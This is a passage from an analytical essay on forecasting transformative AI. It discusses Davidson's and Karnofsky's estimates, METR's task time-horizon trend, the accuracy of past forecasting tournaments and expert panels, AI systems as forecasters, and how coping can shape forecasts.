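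Counting effort also makes the choice of start date less important. Even if people have in some sense been trying to build AI since civilisation began 10,000 years ago, they did nearly all of the work recently. Davidson's best estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% depending on his assumptions. His best estimates for later dates were about 13% by 2060 and about 20% by 2100.

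These figures are a starting point for someone who has not looked at AI itself. The woman in isolation would have counted the years from 2021 to 2026 as five more failures and slightly lowered her estimate of the chance that each unit of effort would succeed. Over the same period, AI systems went from writing short pieces of code to finishing tasks that take a professional days. Davidson's method does show that a few decades of failed attempts are not enough evidence to conclude that AGI must be far off.

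### Whether this century could be exceptional

Many people first react to a forecast of transformative AI by thinking it is too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. Karnofsky once felt this way too, and in 2021 he tried to work out how much evidence such a forecast needs. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and in particular AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He estimated a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

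We can measure the burden of proof by comparing these numbers with Davidson's. Moving from 13% to 50% for 2060 requires evidence that is about seven times as likely if AI is coming by then as if it is not. For 2100 the factor is eight. Karnofsky describes Davidson's probabilities as not much lower than his own, which is true for 2036 but understates the gap for the later dates. Still, a factor of seven or eight is modest, and good evidence about AI's progress could provide it.

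Karnofsky's larger claim, that this may be the most important century, needs much more evidence. He thought that if transformative AI arrived, there was at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought there was at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Together these estimates gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or the other. But humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

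He replies that ours is not a randomly chosen century. Technology hardly advanced for most of human existence, and in the past 10,000 years people have gone from farming to exploring the solar system. If they are likely to found a galactic civilisation at some point in the next 100,000 years, each of those thousand centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it happens. He admits that his figure is still about a hundred times higher than that. He also points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that it can't keep growing at the current rate for more than about 80 more centuries. These facts single out our period and make the claim about this century far less strange, but they don't show that it is true, because they also apply to the twentieth century and perhaps to the twenty-second.

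An objection from economics is that growth should already be speeding up if AI of the kind Karnofsky describes were near. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and such AI could raise that to 100% a year or more. Karnofsky finds the objection reasonable, and it made him more sceptical of dates before 2036. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends the whole record predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Those dates deserve little trust, because the model can't fully account for a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. The argument from long-run growth mainly shows that the assumption of steady growth is based on a short period of history.

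People also object that technologists have been predicting human-level AI for decades. Open Philanthropy's review of old forecasts found that excitement about it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after that. The boom of the early 1980s was largely about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems. This suggests there was one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI rather than a long series. Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy at the time, and it also produced the reports on growth and on Davidson's method, so the evidence comes mostly from one organisation.

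Finally, Karnofsky distrusts any rule that dismisses every claim to be living in the most important century, because somebody may well live in that century and the rule would lead them to deny it. This reply is weaker than it seems, since a rule that is wrong in one century and right in thousands of others would be very well calibrated. The better reason to look at the details is that being wrong in that one century could have extremely serious consequences.

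### Philosophies of technological history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one persist because the two sides have different philosophies of history. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect AGI to remake society and "sceptics" for their opponents. They class the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a strong transformationalist, who regards the change as destiny, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a weak one, who thinks it likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while strong sceptics doubt that such forecasts mean much.

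According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions that science cannot settle:

- whether something that is not alive can be intelligent, and whether we could tell
- how much of the past to use when predicting technology, from a few decades to the whole history of the universe
- whether new ideas will come faster than new obstacles, keep pace with them or fall behind

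Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow, then rapid, then levels off, but they disagree about technological progress as a whole. Kurzweil thinks it stays exponential because a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens. Modis thinks it also follows an S-curve and that we are in the steep middle. The two curves look alike until the S-curve starts to level off, so we can't tell from the data so far which of them is right.

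Extrapolating exponential growth and fitting S-curves have both produced badly wrong forecasts. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and predicted that by 2025 technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but it has passed 90% in the United States.

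Fisher and Severini overstate their case when they conclude that transformationalists have more to prove because they need favourable answers to all three questions. If transformative AI is defined by its effects, it doesn't matter whether the machine is truly intelligent, and one very capable kind of system could be enough even if most technologies stagnated. The question about obstacles is also partly empirical. Economists they cite estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which would slow progress unless the amount of research doubled as fast. AI that does research might provide some of that increase. Fisher and Severini are more convincing when they warn that the forecast can help to fulfil itself, because companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first.

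The best-known sceptical position today is that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticised the use of extinction estimates in policy, set it out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They base their argument on the history of major inventions and also explain why such inventions take time to have an effect. After a method is invented, other people must turn it into useful products, and then organisations must change how they work. Organisations change at a human pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, the effects of AI will take decades and people can stay in control.

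Fast progress on tests does not contradict that argument, which allows for a long delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability having wider effects. In November 2026 Kapoor said he was not surprised by METR's newest results, which showed AI doing worse at open-ended work than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). He welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding needed much more work. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Its defenders can answer that an AI company is about the easiest place to adopt AI. That answer would fail if the same speed-up appeared in hospitals or construction within a few years.

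### METR's time horizons

A forecaster can extend a trend in AI's own abilities instead of comparing AI with other technologies. The most cited trend comes from METR. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, proposed measuring an AI model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI is usually several times faster.

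METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

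log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

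The time horizon of AI models released from 2019 onwards doubled about every seven months, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found it doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

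A working month is about 167 hours. Growing from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6, doublings. If the trend continues, that would take a little over nine months at the recent rate and about 18 months at the older one. The next table gives the same calculation for longer tasks. In its last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, as might happen if AI kept speeding up its own development.

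| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 43 months | 22 months | 17 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 81 months | 42 months | 25 months |

The estimate for the nearest target depends only on the current doubling time. Estimates for the distant targets also depend on whether that doubling time will change, and they spread over several years. The forecaster should also be suspicious of the last column, because if doublings kept shortening like that, the horizon would become infinite after exactly three years. This is the same problem as with Henry Adams's straight line. Some limit has to intervene first, and the trend doesn't show where.

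The forecast depends less on the starting point than on the rate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's older data, found that plausible errors in the human task times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by no more than 10%. If the 27-hour horizon were really 12 hours, a horizon of one working month would arrive only about four months later at the recent rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

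### What could bend the trend

A trend in test results depends on the test. METR revised its task set in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated horizons changed, and METR (2026) attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Even the larger set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR mostly had to estimate how long people would take to complete the tasks in the still harder set of November 2026.

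Cotra's forecast illustrates this problem. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original median. But METR used new, harder tasks, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, and the match neither confirms her forecast nor shows that she was wrong to call it too conservative.

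Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart may not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved steadily would move quickly through the 3-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially, but their result is a reason to be careful about what the next tenfold increase will require.

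Resources are another limit. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Companies could expand this quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. If it used 5% and that share tripled every year, it would reach 100% in under three years, and after that it could grow only as fast as their total computing power. METR considered fitting an S-curve to allow for such limits but decided against it, because the horizons show no sign of levelling off, and without a bend in the data, small changes in the early points produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to fit the curve, but they don't make a ceiling less likely.

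AI-assisted research could accelerate the trend. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A forecast that extended the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of about seven. The models were measured on OpenAI's own code, so the acceleration may be smaller for other kinds of text, and the timing alone does not show that AI assistance caused it.

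The evidence on whether such feedback will continue is mixed. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further. OpenAI was more cautious in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

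### From tests to real work

METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions and a program that checks the answer. The people whose times set the scale have little background knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore means roughly that AI can succeed half the time on well-specified technical tasks that take a newly hired contractor a day. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply the much bigger claim that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

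In other fields METR has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It has the least evidence about work that requires judgement. In one of its new tests, models designed ways of evaluating AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. There was some movement even here. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When the group tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

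AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well their agents do real research tasks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR reports.

The difference is larger if we demand more reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that AI completes 80% of the time. This was about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 inside OpenAI, after an adjustment. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities rather than measuring them directly. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, and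 if more than a fifth of them were, no AI could reach 80%.

If the gap is real and stays the same size, real work would trail the tests by about 18 months at the recent rate and about three years at the older one, since closing a factor of 33 takes about five doublings. That would delay the forecasts in the table without invalidating them. But Naam also finds that the gap roughly tripled between June and the autumn, because performance on OpenAI's real tasks improved much more slowly than the chart implied. If that continues, real work follows a slower trend, and METR's doubling time does not apply to it. Naam's comparison covers only a few months, too short a period to tell a lasting difference in pace from a temporary one.

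## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Enough forecasts of AI have reached their dates to compare them with what happened. The largest set comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They also forecast many nearer-term events, and by mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

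### The 2022 tournament

Participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups had also thought language models were unlikely to score as well as they did on three standard tests. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no question and each group's probability as a single forecast.

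| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

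A forecaster who said 50% every time would have averaged 0.25. But the four mistakes were closely related. Language models improved faster than people expected at nearly everything, so anyone who got one question wrong was likely to get the others wrong too.

Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where this made them less accurate. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The tournament's results therefore don't support a general rule that people underestimate or overestimate new technology.

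Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules work well on such questions. But the no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI tests in the table.

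The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. To see why, suppose three people give an event 20%, 50% and 80%. If it happens, their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. If it doesn't, the order reverses and the average is the same. The median forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 either way. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. A median also can't correct an error that nearly all the participants make, as happened with the Olympiad.

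### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on the early questions could show whose views on extinction to trust. They sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This counts against Hickman's proposal to use short-range forecasting records to decide whose broader view of AI to believe, at least with the records available so far. The tournament also gives no grounds for dismissing people who worry about extinction as poor forecasters, or the unworried as complacent. The group with the higher median estimate of extinction risk did better on the four AI results, but four closely related results are too few to settle a dispute about 2100.

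Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-range questions despite the lack of a correlation. The participants differed so little in accuracy that a correlation with their views on risk would have been hard to detect. Many of the questions also had little to do with how a catastrophe might happen. Forecasting the price of hydrogen, for example, doesn't require knowing anything about whether people could lose control of an AI system.

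The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts over eight years instead of three. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Test scores, revenue and public concern

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. The 421 who took part mostly came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Many were early in careers in AI, and they expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

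| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
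| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except for Cybench. Some were a little easier than they look, because OpenAI announced a new model, o3, soon after the survey opened. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score from 55% to about 72%, and people who answered later could take that into account.

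The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure was out of date. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast also implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, when it actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even with the correct starting figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, still well short of actual revenue.

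Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Many forecasters had doubted that models could invent new threats, but OpenAI's "high" rating could also apply to a model that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training.

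Test scores are easier to forecast partly because there is more data on them. A company may test dozens of models on the same set of tasks, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. Revenue and public concern depend more on what customers and voters decide, and fewer people had tracked either one. Forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so they could not have corrected both errors by assuming that everything would happen sooner or that everything would happen later.

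Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and expected revenue of only about $17 billion. She had thought the usual mistake was the opposite, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical use. For December 2026, her median forecast of the three companies' annualised revenue was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. That wide range is sensible after a year in which most forecasters missed by a factor of two.

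The survey gives another case where short-range accuracy doesn't distinguish between competing long-range views. People who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A year of test results can't show which group is right, because some people in the later group also expect high scores but doubt that they mean much for real work.

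### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's volunteers were unusually enthusiastic about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has recruited a broader group of 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. It surveys them regularly, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. Narayanan is a co-author, which fits his view that near-term forecasts are worth collecting even if extinction estimates are not.

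In 2025 the experts on average gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, in which AI could match or surpass the best people in most fields. They gave 28% to "slow" progress, in which scientific breakthroughs would still come almost entirely from human-run labs. On questions that let forecasters give a range, about half the total spread came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement among them. A minister who consulted only one expert would therefore hear about only part of the uncertainty, even if that expert were frank about her own.

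The panel answered the long-range questions again in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human work.

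If that happens, the experts' median year for AGI is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts gave the condition an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, or 60% overall. Their overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts' forecast sound earlier than it is.

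Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's importance. On the scale they used, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 means one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means one of the millennium, such as farming. The experts' average for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters should respond to news, but one who expects to raise her estimate again next year should raise it now. If these averages keep climbing, it will suggest that the panel has been reacting too slowly.

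AI nearly reached one of the panel's near-term forecasts before the survey closed. The experts forecast the length of the longest software task that any AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

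A few months earlier, the panel had underestimated progress on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still much too low, but the jump in performance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

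Most of the panel's questions are not due to resolve for years, so these two may not be typical. But the programming forecast erred in the same direction as the AI forecasts of 2022.

Later surveys covered AI's harms and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of one that ended on 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. These figures are far higher than those for extinction, as they should be, since a single bad accident could meet the definition. The next survey considered how rapid progress might affect people, and the benefits described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include a ten-year rise in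 life expectancy.

### The Millennium Prize question

One of the panel's forecasts has been put to the test. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, and people had solved only one by 2025. That summer, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records a median expert forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

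Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities thought the problems needed new concepts, which current AI could not supply, and cited the slow progress of the past 25 years. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

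On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, written so that a computer can check every step. Two organisations that maintain the checking software and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

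Whether the 20% forecast counts as a miss, with a Brier score of 0.64, depends on the question's exact terms, which Murphy and colleagues set out in an appendix. The answer is yes if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. If the Clay Institute makes no credible report, the answer is no.

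On 4 December, the Clay Institute responded to the announcement of Anthropic's Riemann proof with its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but asked for rigorous human understanding of the proof, as Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) reports. The institute will pay the prize only after mathematicians broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

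The forecasting question does not require a prize, though. A lenient judge might accept the December statement as a report that there is a solution, while a strict one might wait for the institute to confirm it explicitly. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities had noted that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award. They thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, but the question could be resolved before the prize is awarded.

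Alpöge guided the search himself, starting from a simpler problem, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The five mathematicians would also have to judge whether he or somebody else could have managed without that suggestion.

There is plenty of time to settle the question for 2030, and there is a second candidate. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* reports that OpenAI has announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The 2027 deadline is tighter. If the judges decide by then that the answer is yes, the median expert's 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect. If the Clay Institute's confirmation comes a month too late, the same forecast scores 0.01. In either case, the Riemann hypothesis was solved about fourteen months after the survey, and the median expert had thought AI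 was unlikely to help solve any Millennium problem within twice that time.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares these systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events, which require more judgement to forecast.

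In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In February the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

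Drawing level here means the difference was too small to distinguish from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least this large in the same direction would turn up about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal skill or a small advantage for either side.

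Another problem with the comparison is that the superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for how hard the newer questions are. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many of the questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with enough AI entries, one will eventually win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one such win would be 64%. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute also concedes that its human baseline is ageing, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

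Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turned out to be yes, the bot team scored 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to yes and p is the probability the professionals gave. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

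The bots averaged −1.25 against the professional forecasters, a gap that Metaculus did not find statistically significant. In spring 2025 they had averaged −20. If the professionals gave the correct answer a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it a little over 69%. The professionals still did better individually, with nine of the ten beating every bot.

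That July, Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten). A bot had come third, behind two people, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions. He judged the best bots and the best people too close to rank, though bots may be slightly ahead in finance and people in everything else. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would never be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays such a large part in them. A tie is consistent with their prediction. Alexander thinks the next year or two will show whether bots stop at the human level or pass it.

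### From months to decades

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within months. Alexander also asked two AI forecasting services longer-term questions. They put the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. This agreement is only limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because all three may have relied on the same published evidence and made the same mistakes.

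Alexander then asked the two services about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was too unlike those they had already forecast well. He admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it challenged his views. His reason may still be sound, since AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on questions about AI, as in the 2022 tournament.

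Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may have learned habits that work less well over decades. Metaculus instructs its own bots to remember that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a three-month contest. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest turned out no, and the no-change rule was hard to beat in 2022. But anyone who relied on it too heavily in 2022 would have failed to predict the Olympiad gold only three years later.

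Suppose there is a 3% chance each quarter that some breakthrough will upset a long-standing trend. One forecaster knows this and always says 3%, while another always says 0%. Their average Brier scores would be 0.0291 and 0.0300, a difference that would take a very long time to notice. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%, and the second forecaster, reasoning the same way, would still put it at 0%.

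## When optimism and pessimism are ways of coping

Long-range forecasts take a long time to check, so some people may hold on to one partly because it makes them feel better. A translator who fears losing her work may take comfort in the idea that AI is a bubble. A father who cannot bear to keep wondering whether AI will end in disaster may find it easier to be sure that it will. This doesn't imply that most forecasters think this way, or that those who do are wrong.

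### Coping and motivated reasoning

In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman defined coping as the effort to manage demands that strain or exceed a person's resources. Problem-focused coping aims to change the situation, as when the worried translator retrains as a court interpreter. Emotion-focused coping aims to change how she feels about it. She might go running, talk to a friend or tell herself that clients will always prefer a human. Emotion-focused coping is often sensible, especially when she can't change the situation. But reassuring herself about what clients will always prefer might distort her view of the future, which running won't do.

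Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, often unnoticed, by what a person wants to believe. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can believe what they want only if they find a justification that looks reasonable, so they search their memories for supporting facts and examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. In her earlier experiment, students read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the article, coffee drinking made no difference. If heavy coffee drinkers had doubted the article because they knew more about coffee, the men should have shown the same pattern as the women.

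A comforting forecast can also have other causes. Suppose four translators each give a 5% chance that AI will take most of their work within five years:

- Anna last used a translation program in 2015 and thinks they are all still that bad.
- Boris sells a training course for new translators.
- Chen belongs to an association whose members treat gloom about the profession as disloyal.
- Dora lies awake worrying about her rent, and sleeps once she has decided it won't happen.

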